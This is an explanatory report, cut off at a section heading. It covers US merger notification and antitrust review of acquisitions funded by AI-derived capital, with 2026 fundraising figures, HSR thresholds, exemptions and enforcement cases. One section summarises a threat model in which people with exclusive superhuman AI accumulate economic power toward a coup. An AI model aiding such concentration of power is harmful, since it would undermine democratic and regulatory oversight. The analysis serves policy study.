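# Merger review and antitrust scrutiny of acquisitions funded by AI-derived capital

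## What is AI-derived capital, and what is merger review meant to check?

Merger review is how governments check whether the purchase of a company would harm competition. When two rivals combine, or when a company buys a supplier that its rivals depend on, customers may have fewer firms to choose from, and prices can rise or quality fall. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) share this work. Most other large economies have a similar agency, such as the European Commission or the UK's Competition and Markets Authority.

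AI-derived capital is money or valuable shares that come from artificial intelligence. A company can earn it by selling AI services, raise it from investors who want a stake in AI, or make it by using an AI system privately, for instance to trade on financial markets. Some of this money now goes into buying other companies. Merger review developed around firms buying their competitors, but a person or company enriched by AI might buy control of firms in industries where it has never competed. These could include sectors on which a country's security or basic functioning depends, such as energy, communications, defence supply and chips.

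### Sales, investment and private use

Sales of AI services have grown very fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, against $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). It still made an operating loss of $1.3 billion after spending $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is further from profit. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, as Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reported. So neither lab yet has a surplus from customers with which to buy other companies, and the money they have for acquisitions is money raised from outside.

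There is a great deal of AI-derived capital. Anthropic (2026) announced a $30 billion round in February at a valuation of $380 billion. In May it raised $65 billion more at $965 billion, according to a release from GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Between those two rounds OpenAI raised $122 billion at $852 billion, with $50 billion pledged by Amazon and $30 billion each by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (the headline is in Singapore dollars). In November OpenAI reportedly raised another $15 billion, half of what it had first sought, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, so there is some limit to how much investors will put in.

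Anthropic then sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. The offering raised $81.3 billion, with about $79.4 billion going to the company before fees and the rest to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies, the largest being Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock that generally carries no votes. Observer reported that Anthropic told investors it may spend part of the proceeds on acquisitions but disclosed no material agreement to do so.

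These 2026 rounds total roughly $200 billion for Anthropic and $137 billion for OpenAI, but the totals overstate what either could spend on acquisitions. Amazon made $35 billion of its pledge conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching artificial general intelligence. Google's and AMD's purchases in the November placement count toward earlier commitments, so some of the money may be counted twice. Most of the rest is already set aside for other spending. By July, OpenAI had more than $665 billion of chip and data-centre commitments, according to a figure from The Information repeated in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

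A highly valued company does not need cash, however, because it can pay with its own shares. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, was worth $800 billion in 2025 and $1.25 trillion after it merged in February 2026 with xAI, Musk's AI company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In August it closed its purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, for $60 billion in stock. Newcomer's *Two Huge Exits Show the Power of a16z’s Megafund Model* calls this the largest buyout ever of a start-up backed by venture capital. When companies can pay in shares, a rise in AI valuations directly increases their ability to buy other companies, even if they earn no profit. That ability lasts only as long as their share prices hold up.

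Individuals hold some of this wealth too. Reuters estimated that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held a stake worth about $20 billion at the offer price, and a marketplace for private shares estimated that 598 employees had at least $100 million. Both estimates appear in Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation*. This wealth is on paper, but a founder who sells or borrows against a stake can buy a company in any industry without asking a board of directors.

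Private use is mostly hypothetical. A lab with a system far better than anything on sale could keep it and use it to trade securities, find companies priced below the value of their assets, or design products for its subsidiaries to make. Hedge funds have traded with machine-learning models for years, but no leading AI lab has disclosed a fortune made by keeping its best system to itself, and the labs' computing bills push them toward selling access widely. Private use matters here because it would be hard to see. Anthropic had to publish its revenue, its losses and its plans for the money to list its shares, but a private company that made the same sum by trading might disclose nothing to the public until it bought something.

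### What the money buys

So far the labs have mostly bought small software companies close to their own products. Crunchbase, a database of start-up deals, counted six purchases by OpenAI in 2026 by March, against eight in all of 2025, including the $6.5 billion purchase of io, the designer Jony Ive's hardware start-up. Inc. Russia, which gives these figures, lists only one 2026 purchase by Anthropic, Vercept, a start-up that builds AI agents to operate software interfaces, but that count may be out of date. In June OpenAI agreed, subject to approval, to buy Ona, whose technology would let its Codex coding assistant work on long tasks (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI's latest acquisition could see big changes on the way for Codex*). In November OpenAI announced it would buy Pierre, which makes tools for storing and reviewing code.

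Outsiders can see little of this. OpenAI does not disclose the terms of most of its purchases. The founder of NextSlide, a start-up whose software turns notes into presentations, announced its sale to OpenAI several months after the deal had closed.

The purchases that would take AI money into the physical economy are still plans. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, was trying to raise $100 billion to buy manufacturers and rebuild their operations with AI. Investor documents described the fund as a "manufacturing transformation vehicle" for sectors including chipmaking, defence and aerospace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Jeff Bezos raising $100 billion to bring AI to factories?* (2026). The AI would come from Prometheus, which Bezos runs with the scientist Vik Bajaj. The company is developing models of how physical objects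 behave, such as where a metal part will crack. The Daily Upside's *Getting Physical*, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that the holding company would take stakes in firms that Prometheus's own technology could disrupt, which matters for competition.

Bezos confirmed on the record in June that Prometheus had raised $12 billion, at a valuation of $41 billion, from himself and backers including JPMorgan, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs. *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that he and Bajaj would not discuss the plan to buy industrial companies. They had announced no such purchase by early December. The fund would also only partly fit the label of AI-derived capital, because Bezos made his fortune at Amazon and much of the $100 billion would come from large asset managers and sovereign funds. AI would provide the reason for investing and the skill that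 Bezos hopes to apply to the companies once he owns them.

On 23 November, the same month as Anthropic's offering, Brookfield (2026), a Canadian asset manager with over $1 trillion under management, agreed to pay $1.7 billion for PGP Glass, which makes glass packaging for perfume, food and medicines in India and Sri Lanka. Brookfield promises an "AI-led transformation" of the business, covering planning, production efficiency and quality control, but its money comes from an ordinary private-equity fund. A plan to use AI in a factory therefore doesn't show that the buyer has better AI than anyone else, and would be a poor test for which deals deserve a closer look.

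### Could an AI lead become control of the wider economy?

The concern extends beyond any single purchase. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that very capable AI could let a handful of people seize power even in an established democracy. In one route it describes, senior figures in an AI project or a government gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in areas such as strategic planning, persuasion and cyber attack, and use them to build up power until a coup is possible. The paper is about control of a state, but buying companies would be one way to accumulate power beforehand. It also recommends that governments procure AI for critical systems from several independent providers, which is possible only if several remain.

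The economic version of the argument is roughly that if one owner had AI that did engineering, management and research much better and more cheaply than anything others could obtain, many companies would be worth more to that owner than to anyone else. The owner could then outbid every other buyer and still profit. Each purchase would bring income for the next and could also bring data to improve the AI. Newsbeast's *Τζεφ Μπέζος*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the Bezos holding company would have access to data from the firms it owned to train Prometheus's systems. If this happened in enough industries, the owner would control goods essential to governments and other firms, perhaps without a dominant share of any one market.

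Much depends on how large the lead is and how long it lasts. If two or three buyers have comparable AI, they will bid against one another and the sellers will collect most of the gain. No leader looks secure now. OpenAI's valuation was more than twice Anthropic's in March 2026, but Anthropic's was higher by May. Valuations are a rough guide to ability, but investors who expected a permanent winner would probably not have changed their minds so quickly. Whether the leader keeps its best systems to itself matters just as much. If it sells them, any company can buy access, and the advantage in running a glass factory or an engine plant goes to whoever knows the plant.

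Defenders of such purchases can reply that buying companies is ordinary commerce. The seller agrees to the price, the buyer risks its own money, and businesses ought to be sold to owners who can run them better. People who made fortunes in oil, railways and software have all bought companies in other industries. Customers gain if the new owner makes things more cheaply, and Bezos told Hoffman that people would build many more things if projects needed fewer engineers and less time. On this view, a regulator can't learn whether a purchase does harm from where the buyer's money came from.

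The reply is persuasive for the deals made so far. OpenAI buying a maker of code-review tools raises at most the familiar question of whether rival coding assistants lose access to those tools. The reply falls short when purchases accumulate. Fifty purchases might each be harmless to competition in their own markets, yet together give one owner a degree of control over the economy that no voter or regulator had agreed to. Someone who accepts that ordinary commerce justifies each purchase can still object to the total, on grounds of political power as much as prices. Whether merger law can address that objection depends on what it lets the agencies see and stop.

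### Being told of a deal and having grounds to stop it

US merger review has two separate parts, notification and legality. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (the HSR Act), buyers and sellers in deals above certain sizes must notify the FTC and the DOJ in advance and wait before closing. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly, whether or not the parties had to file. To stop a deal before it closes, an agency generally has to persuade a federal judge.

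A purchase may therefore have to be reported to the agencies even when they have no grounds to block it. If a fund bought the operator of an electricity grid for several billion dollars, it would normally have to file. But if it owned no other grid and sold nothing that the operator or its competitors needed, the agencies would, on the usual analysis, have no case. The agencies can also challenge deals that did not have to be reported. In 2012 Bazaarvoice, whose software ran customer reviews on retailers' websites, bought its closest rival, PowerReviews, in such a deal. The DOJ investigated and sued, and in January 2014 a federal judge ruled that the purchase broke Section 7.

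If the waiting period runs out and neither agency sues, the parties may close, but the HSR Act leaves both agencies free to challenge the deal later. They seldom want to, because separating companies that have already merged their staff and systems is much harder than keeping them apart. Advance notice therefore matters a lot, and a rule that only decides who must file can have a large effect on which deals are stopped.

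These rules affect two kinds of buyer very differently. A visible incumbent is a large company that regulators already know as a leader in the market concerned or a related one, as Google is in online search. The agencies may have its documents from earlier cases, and when it buys a competitor they can compare its market share with the target's. An AI-advantaged buyer is a person or firm whose means to buy companies, or skill in running them, comes from having better AI than others. It may have no share of the market it is entering, so the agencies have no overlap to measure. The same company can be either, depending on what it buys. OpenAI is a visible incumbent when it acquires a coding tool, but it would be a newcomer with a great deal of money if it bought a jet engine maker.

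## How does Hart-Scott-Rodino notification work?

Suppose a founder of an AI lab sells some shares and agrees to pay $400 million in cash for a company that makes transformers for electricity grids. Even if the founder has never owned a business in that industry, both sides must file under the HSR Act, which applies to "all persons" whose deals pass certain size tests. Individuals must file just as companies do, regardless of whether the buyer's money came from AI, oil or an inheritance.

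The FTC adjusts the tests' dollar thresholds each year in line with gross national product. The 2026 figures here come from the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act*. They apply to deals that close on or after 17 February 2026, according to the law firm Bracewell's client note *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* (2026).

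### Working out who must file

Each side must identify its ultimate parent entity, the person or firm at the top of its chain of control. Under the FTC's rules, a person controls a company by holding at least half of its voting shares or having a contractual right to appoint at least half of its directors. In a partnership, control means a right to at least half of the profits, or to at least half of the assets if the partnership dissolves. If the founder buys through a new, wholly owned company, the founder is the ultimate parent. If several cousins own the transformer maker and none of them has half, the transformer maker is its own ultimate parent because nobody controls it.

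A person can run a company without controlling it under the Hart-Scott-Rodino rules. A founder who holds 5% of a lab and has no right to appoint its directors is not its ultimate parent, so the founder and the lab count as separate buyers.

The size-of-transaction test counts everything the buyer will hold in the target after the deal closes, including what it already held. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) describes the test as covering aggregate holdings of shares, assets or interests in unincorporated businesses. The 2026 threshold is $133.9 million. A buyer who owns $60 million of a company's shares and buys another $80 million crosses it with a total of $140 million, although neither purchase would do so alone. The founder's $400 million is also well above the threshold.

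For deals worth more than $133.9 million but no more than $535.5 million, the parties must also meet the size-of-person test. One side needs annual sales or total assets of at least $267.8 million, and the other needs at least $26.8 million. A target that is not a manufacturer and falls short of the higher figure must reach the lower one in assets, because its sales don't count. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* explains that each side's size includes its ultimate parent and everything the parent controls. An individual's size includes investments and other income-producing property but not things like a home. A founder with a billion dollars of lab shares passes easily, and so does a transformer maker with $300 million in sales.

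A deal worth more than $535.5 million is reportable regardless of the size of the parties, unless an exemption applies. Congress and the FTC have created a number of exemptions. An avoidance rule also lets the agencies disregard deal structures that people adopt to escape filing.

A buyer that builds up a stake in stages may have to file several times. The 2026 thresholds for voting shares are $133.9 million, $267.8 million, $1.339 billion, 25% of the company if that stake is worth more than $2.678 billion, and 50%. After filing, the buyer has a year from the end of the waiting period to cross the threshold it named. If it does, it can keep buying without a new notice until five years after the waiting period ended, provided it stays below the next threshold. JD Supra's *FTC increases 2026 thresholds for HSR filings and interlocking directorates* describes this exemption. A buyer that reaches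 50% has control and need not file to buy the rest. If a buyer acquires a large stake gradually, the agencies should therefore learn of it well before the buyer gains control.

### What the parties send in

The buyer and seller each file, usually after signing an agreement or a letter of intent. The buyer owes the filing fee, although the parties can agree to split it (FTC, 2025). The fee rises with the value of the deal, and the founder would pay $110,000.

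| Value of the deal in 2026 | Filing fee |
|---|---|
| Less than $189.6 million | $35,000 |
| $189.6 million to less than $586.9 million | $110,000 |
| $586.9 million to less than $1.174 billion | $275,000 |
| $1.174 billion to less than $2.347 billion | $440,000 |
| $2.347 billion to less than $5.869 billion | $875,000 |
| $5.869 billion or more | $2,460,000 |

Since March 2026, filers have again been able to use a form that dates from 1978, which the FTC had changed only modestly before 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), from the case that brought the old form back, describes what it requires. Filers identify the parties, describe the shares or assets changing hands, and state the percentage the buyer will hold and its value. They attach annual reports, financial statements and any studies or analyses of the acquisition.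 They break down their revenue by industry and list each group's entities, shareholders and shareholdings in other entities. If both sides earn revenue in the same industry, they also list where they sell, and the buyer lists its recent acquisitions in that industry.

In the founder's case, the two revenue lists would not overlap. Staff would learn a good deal about the transformer maker and the terms of the sale, but not necessarily how the founder became rich, because filers do not have to state that. The deal documents might also explain the founder's plans, if anyone had written them down.

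### The thirty days and after

Once the filings are complete, the parties generally wait 30 days, during which the buyer can't take over the business. The wait is 15 days for some sales out of bankruptcy and for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers cash directly to a company's shareholders. In January 2025 the FTC filed a complaint against three oil companies, alleging that the target had let the buyer and an affiliate run significant parts of its daily operations before closing. The companies settled for $5.6 million, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. A founder who wants to install AI systems in the transformer plants would also have to wait before directing the work there.

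Both agencies receive every filing, but only one investigates any given deal. They decide which one through a procedure called clearance. Staff at that agency can then ask the parties to provide documents voluntarily and call customers or competitors. If staff need more than 30 days, the buyer can withdraw and resubmit its filing, which gives them another 30.

The parties can also ask the agencies to end the wait early. In fiscal year 2016 the agencies granted 1,102 of 1,374 such requests. They suspended the practice in 2021 and granted eight between fiscal years 2022 and 2024. In fiscal year 2025 they granted 265 of 911. The FTC publishes these grants on its website but must otherwise keep filings confidential unless a case begins. A private buyer who does not want attention might therefore wait the full 30 days.

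If the investigating agency still has doubts when the waiting period is about to end, it can issue a Second Request for more documents and data. The parties then can't close until both have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed. For a cash tender offer or bankruptcy sale, the wait is ten days after the buyer complies. The FTC has cited a 2014 American Bar Association estimate that a Second Request cost recipients $4.3 million on average and added 7.9 months. By the end of the extended waiting period, the agency has to go to court, reach a settlement or let the deal close.

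In July 2026 the DOJ returned to a lighter version of this procedure, which it calls a targeted Second Request. DOJ lawyers and the parties sign a timing agreement under which the parties first send the material most likely to resolve the DOJ's concerns. The DOJ can then close the investigation, narrow the request or require everything it asked for. Its new model agreement has an optional track called Expedited Consideration, in which the DOJ's leadership gives a formal response within a set time, according to a passage by the law firm Goodwin reprinted in *DOJ Formalizes Targeted HSR Merger Review Process* (2026).

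Davis Polk's *DOJ revives expedited merger review process* (2026) warns clients that the parties have to make concessions on timing in exchange. The DOJ also kept the option of using an unmodified Second Request, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Implements Expedited Consideration Merger Review Process* (2026). The approach should save money when the possible harm is clear at the outset, such as when two firms sell the same test equipment. It would probably help less with an unfamiliar kind of buyer, because the lawyers have to decide early which issues matter.

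### How many deals get a closer look

Parties reported 2,006 deals worth a total of $2.5 trillion in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025). The FTC and DOJ calculate their rates from 1,944 of these, leaving out deals for which they had no power to issue a Second Request. One of the two agencies obtained clearance to investigate 189 of the 1,944 deals (9.7%). The agencies issued Second Requests for 41 (2.1%), 20 from the FTC and 21 from the DOJ. Over the previous nine years, the Second Request rate ranged from 1.6% to 3.0%. Filings have since increased, with more than 2,000 deals reported in the first ten months of fiscal 2026, according to HaystackID's *July HSR Reported Transactions Climb to 233* (2026).

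Larger deals get more scrutiny. The agencies issued Second Requests in four of the 19 deals worth over $10 billion and in none of the 61 worth less than $150 million. They issued five in the 236 deals in the founder's range of $300 million to $500 million.

The agencies also counted 18 merger enforcement actions in the year, two of them against unreported deals. They began litigation in five, and in the rest the parties settled, restructured the deal or abandoned it. A low rate of Second Requests does not show that the agencies are missing much, since most purchases don't threaten competition. But the ten cases they chose to describe suggest what catches their attention, because in every one the complaint or settlement concerned competition between the two sides. The closest to an outsider's purchase was the attempt by GTCR, a private-equity firm, to buy Surmodics, which makes coatings for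 medical devices. GTCR already owned a competing maker, Biocoat, so the FTC could point to an overlap. (The FTC lost in court, although the parties sold off part of Biocoat's business.) The founder owns no competing business, so the transformer deal would most likely close after 30 days without a Second Request.

### The expanded form and the Texas ruling

For about a year from 10 February 2025, filers had to give the agencies much more information. The FTC had proposed an overhaul of the form in June 2023, with 34 new categories of information, and adopted a reduced version with about 20 in October 2024. The FTC argued that the old form suited traditional corporate structures and left staff unable to tell who would make competitive decisions after a merger.

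The difference is clearest for investment funds. On the older form, filers name people and firms holding 5% or more of the buyer, but for a limited partnership they name only the general partner who manages it. The expanded form also required filers to name limited partners holding 5% or more if they had a right to choose or approve board members. That could matter for a fund like the one Jeff Bezos has sought to raise from sovereign funds and large asset managers.

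Filers on the older form do not list their officers and directors. On the expanded form, buyers had to name some of them, broadly those who held similar posts at other companies in the target's industry. Staff using the older form have to work out competitive overlaps from the revenue figures and the attached documents. The expanded form required each side to describe its products that competed with the other's, including known products still in development, and any significant supply relationships between the two sides. An AI company about to enter a market might have no revenue there yet, so the older form's revenue codes would not reveal the overlap.

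Buyers also had to explain their reasons for the deal, and the parties had to disclose subsidies from certain foreign governments and some defence or intelligence contracts. These requirements would not have changed which deals had to be reported, because the FTC left the filing thresholds unchanged, and they did not include a question about the buyer's AI. They would have given agency staff a better account of why an outsider wanted to buy a transformer maker and who was behind the funding.

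Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued over the rule in January 2025. On 12 February 2026 Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas vacated it, cancelling it for everyone, not just the groups that had sued. The HSR Act lets the FTC require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for judging whether a deal may break the antitrust laws. Kernodle read those words to mean that a rule's benefits must reasonably outweigh its costs, following earlier decisions on power-plant emissions and fishing boats.

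Judge Kernodle used the government's own cost estimate. The average filing would take 105 hours instead of 37, and at $583 an hour the extra 68 hours came to $39,644 per filing, or about $139 million a year across all filings. The Chamber thought the true burden was much higher, but he found no need to decide. The FTC's main claim was that the new form would catch harmful mergers that the old one missed, but its lawyers, asked repeatedly, could not name one illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have prevented. The FTC also said the form would save its staff time, but by its own figures about 92% of reported deals never led to an investigation, and the people filing those would bear the cost too. Kernodle also held the rule arbitrary and capricious, partly because the FTC had not adequately explained why it rejected cheaper alternatives, such as asking companies to provide documents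 voluntarily.

The FTC's lawyers called it "an insanely lofty standard" to demand examples of past illegal mergers, and their objection has some merit. An agency that lets a deal through because the filing looked harmless often has no reason to examine it again, so the mistakes a better form would prevent are hard to list. The cost also looks smaller relative to the deals, since two filings at $39,644 each come to about $79,000, or 0.02% of the founder's $400 million.

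Researchers can look for missed mergers by checking what happened to prices afterwards, and the FTC relied on a study of hospital mergers that did this. Kernodle pointed out that the FTC had issued Second Requests in the troublesome mergers, so the old form had worked as intended. Those mergers went through because the agency lacked money or evidence, or made an error. On the record before him, the FTC had asserted the expanded form's main benefit without demonstrating it. It is still unknown whether the expanded form would have caught more mergers, and one year of use may not be enough to tell.

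The FTC appealed, and on 19 March 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Texas, refused to keep the rule in effect during the appeal, as Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay* (2026) reports. The FTC (2026) returned to the older form but continued to accept the expanded one from anyone who chose to use it. It said the older form was insufficient for modern mergers and, with the DOJ, asked for public comments. On 26 May the court paused the appeal through 31 December 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026). The FTC had told the court that it aimed to publish any proposed replacement by the end of the year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Fifth Circuit Grants Abeyance in Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR) Appeal* (2026). In November the FTC was still reviewing the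 comments, the National Law Review reported.

### What happens to people who don't file

A person who closes a reportable deal without filing, or before the waiting period ends, faces a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each day of the violation. This figure comes from the eCFR's *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) and was still in force in July 2026. The penalty normally rises with inflation, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment because a lapse in government funding had left it without price data for October 2025, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. A year's violation could cost about $19.4 million, which is a small part of the price of a billion-dollar purchase, but the agencies can also sue to undo the deal.

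Wealthy individuals have paid penalties for failing to file. Ryan Cohen, the chief executive of the video-game retailer GameStop, agreed to pay $985,320 for not filing when he bought shares in Wells Fargo. Small stakes bought purely as an investment can be exempt, but the government alleged that Cohen meant to influence the bank's business decisions.

The largest penalty for a failure to file came in November 2026. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart valves, had bought the developer JC Medical for $115 million plus about $1.8 million in later payments, just under the $119.5 million filing threshold then in force. It had also promised to invest $25 million in Genesis MedTech, the other company in the deal. The government alleged that the investment was partly payment for JC Medical and raised the price above the threshold. Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million. Both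 deny breaking the law, and the judgment contains no finding that they did, according to the National Law Review.

A day after that purchase, Edwards agreed to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's only American competitor with a similar valve in clinical trials. Edwards had to report the deal because it was worth $945 million, and the FTC won an injunction against it. If the price had been below the reporting threshold, the FTC might have learned of the overlap only after Edwards owned both companies.

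The agencies find unreported deals through the news, the trade press, and tips from competitors, customers and suppliers. Sometimes the parties come forward. In fiscal year 2025 the agencies received 31 late filings, and they generally do not seek penalties for a first, honest mistake that the parties correct promptly. The agencies have less information when an individual buys a private company through a holding company, though the target's customers would usually notice a new owner.

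### Copies for the states

State attorneys general can also sue to block a merger, but federal law does not entitle them to see the filings. Some states have passed laws to obtain them, based on a model act completed in 2024 by the Uniform Law Commission, a nonprofit that drafts legislation for states. Washington's law took effect on 27 July 2025 and Colorado's on 6 August, according to Morgan Lewis' *Mini-HSR Acts Take Effect in Washington and Colorado* (2025). California's governor signed a version in February 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of 2 March, Indiana's bill had passed one chamber, according to Mayer Brown's *State Pre-Merger Notification Legislation Tracker* (2026).

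Under the model act, a party that files federally must send a copy to the state if its principal place of business is there, or if its annual net sales there are at least 20% of the federal threshold (20% is $26.78 million in 2026). In California, the copy will be due within one business day of the federal filing, according to Manatt's *Estimated Profit* (2026). Washington can fine a party up to $10,000 a day for not sending one, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Washington and Colorado Enact Groundbreaking State-Level Merger Notification Requirements* (2025).

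The states have added no waiting period of their own, but an attorney general can share a filing with counterparts in states with similar laws (Paul Weiss, 2026). From January, California's attorney general will receive copies of the filings that OpenAI and Anthropic make as buyers, because both have their headquarters in San Francisco. The attorney general will not learn of deals exempt from federal notification this way, because there will be no filing to copy.

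## Which purchases never have to be notified?

The HSR Act of 1976 required notice of large purchases of voting securities and assets, and it let the FTC exempt kinds of deals that were "not likely to violate the antitrust laws". The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* (1978), which introduced the first rules, counted 11 exemptions in the Act, and the FTC has added others since. Some exemptions let a buyer spend billions of dollars, or acquire dozens of companies, without telling the FTC or the Justice Department. Most rest on the idea that a purchase is unlikely to hurt competition if the buyer gains no say over a company or already had it. The agencies can still challenge an exempt deal under Section 7, but they have to learn of it without a filing.

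### Small deals, and how they add up

Under the original Act, a buyer had to file if it would end up with more than $15 million of the target's shares and assets, or at least 15% of them, and if both sides were large enough. Fifteen million dollars in 1976 is worth a little under $90 million today. In 2000 Congress raised the figure to $50 million, dropped the 15% alternative and tied future increases to national output, which is how the threshold reached $133.9 million. The threshold is meant to spare small businesses the cost of filing and let the agencies concentrate on the deals that matter, but price is only a rough guide to which ones do. For example, JC Medical, a heart-valve developer that Edwards Lifesciences bought for about $117 million, was one of only two companies testing its kind of device on patients in the United States.

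The threshold applies to each target separately. According to an FTC overview, a buyer adds up the shares, assets and controlling interests it gets from the same "acquired person" in the same transaction. An acquired person is an ultimate parent and everything it controls. Suppose the founder of the AI lab buys ten companies that make relays, insulators and control software for electricity grids, each from a different owner and each for $100 million. The founder would spend $1 billion without having to file. If one parent owned all ten and sold them together, the founder would have to report the purchase.

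Earlier purchases from the same parent sometimes count. LegalFix's *Section 801.13* and CustomsMobile's *16 CFR 801.14* reproduce the FTC rules on when they do.

| What the buyer already holds | Does it count toward a new purchase? |
|---|---|
| Voting shares in a company under the same parent, without control | Yes, however long ago the buyer got them |
| Assets from the same parent, acquired in the last 180 days | Yes if the buyer is now buying more assets, no if it is buying shares |
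| A whole company that the same parent used to own | No |
| A partnership or LLC interest that does not give control | No |
| Anything from a different parent | No |

A conglomerate could therefore sell the founder a relay maker for $100 million in January and a software unit for $100 million in June without anyone filing. By June the relay maker is no longer part of the seller's group, so its value isn't added to the second sale. This works only if the two sales really are separate. If the parties agree on both at once, they have one transaction worth $200 million.

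Counting target by target makes sense because antitrust law is mostly concerned with what one purchase does to one market, and if unrelated purchases added up, every large investor would have to file each time it bought anything. But the rule gives the agencies no automatic notice of accumulation. An owner who buys fifty companies in fifty industries, each for less than the threshold, never has to report any of them.

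### Stakes held "solely for the purpose of investment"

A buyer can acquire up to 10% of a company's voting shares without filing if it buys them "solely for the purpose of investment". The exemption applies whatever the stake costs (FTC, 1996). A passive buyer could acquire a tenth of a grid operator worth $60 billion, for $6 billion, without reporting it. Without the exemption, pension funds and other ordinary shareholders would have to notify the agencies and wait 30 days before many routine stock purchases.

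To qualify for the exemption, a buyer must not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. In 1978 the FTC listed conduct that could be inconsistent with this, including nominating a director, proposing something that needs shareholders' approval, asking other shareholders for their votes, placing one's own officer or employee on the company's board, and competing with the company. Voting one's shares is allowed. According to a letter on the FTC website, the agency's staff require investors to show that their intent is passive, and presume that a competitor's intent is not passive unless the competitor can show otherwise. An AI lab that bought 8% of a rival lab would therefore have trouble claiming the exemption, but it could easily claim it for 8% of an electricity company, provided it left the management alone.

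In one of the FTC's examples, a buyer acquires 6% of a company as a passive investor and later decides to take part in its management. The buyer does not have to file for the shares it already has, but it can't use the exemption to buy more. A founder could thus hold 9% for years and then start pressing for changes without having to file, as long as the founder bought no more shares. The agencies might well ask, though, whether the founder had ever intended to be passive. In another example, the buyer goes from 6% to 13%, and the second purchase is not exempt regardless of what the buyer intends.

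The agencies have mostly penalised investors who were active from the start. In 2014 and 2015 the hedge fund ValueAct bought, without filing a notification, more than $2.5 billion of shares in Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two oil-service companies that had agreed to merge. The DOJ alleged that ValueAct had planned all along to use its position to influence the merger and had met executives of both companies. ValueAct settled in 2016 for $11 million, the record for a failure to file until 2026, according to Weil's *Mind the Threshold*. Ryan Cohen, who paid a penalty over his Wells Fargo shares, had communicated with the bank's leadership about a board seat.

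A case can also end without a fine. In 2011 another hedge fund, Third Point, bought Yahoo shares without filing while it asked people about their interest in becoming Yahoo's chief executive or joining its board. The FTC settled the case in 2015 with restrictions on Third Point's later use of the exemption and no penalty.

Section 7 similarly exempts people who buy shares solely for investment and do not use them to reduce competition. Texas v. BlackRock (2025) is about that exemption. Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, three asset managers that each hold shares in most large American companies. Together they held roughly 30% of Peabody Energy, a coal producer, as well as shares in its competitors. The states alleged that the three used their votes, private talks with executives and membership of climate groups to press the coal companies to produce less,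 which raised the price of coal. The asset managers replied that they were passive investors and that asking companies about climate risk is normal for shareholders.

In August 2025 Judge Jeremy Kernodle, who later struck down the expanded HSR form, let most of the case go forward. He reasoned that the exemption depends on how investors use their shares, so they could not qualify just by holding a minority stake and seeking no board seat. The FTC and the DOJ had filed a statement supporting the states on the antitrust claims. At that stage Kernodle had to assume that the states' allegations were true, and he did not decide whether the asset managers had reduced coal output.

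The ruling concerns legality and did not change who must file, but it gives large shareholders reason to be careful, because an investor can now lose the protection of being passive through private meetings and the threat of a hostile vote. The ruling would be less useful against an AI-advantaged buyer with 9% each of a grid operator, a telephone company and a chipmaker, because the coal case depended on the three asset managers holding shares in competing companies.

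### Shares without votes

The Act covers securities that let the holder vote for directors, either now or after conversion into another kind of share. It doesn't cover bonds, ordinary loans or stock that never carries a vote. Convertible stock is within the Act's definition, but an FTC rule exempts the purchase and requires the holder to file before converting. The reasoning is that an investor without a vote can't choose the people who run the company, and that the agencies will be notified if the investor ever seeks to convert.

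A buyer of non-voting stock doesn't have to file, however much it spends. The $26 billion of stock that Anthropic placed with technology companies in November, for example, generally carries no votes. A company that relies on one investor for its next round of funding or its computing power is likely to listen to that investor even if the investor has no votes. Those arrangements are usually made by contract, and they don't trigger a filing because the requirement depends on votes.

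### Partnerships, LLCs and buyers that nobody controls

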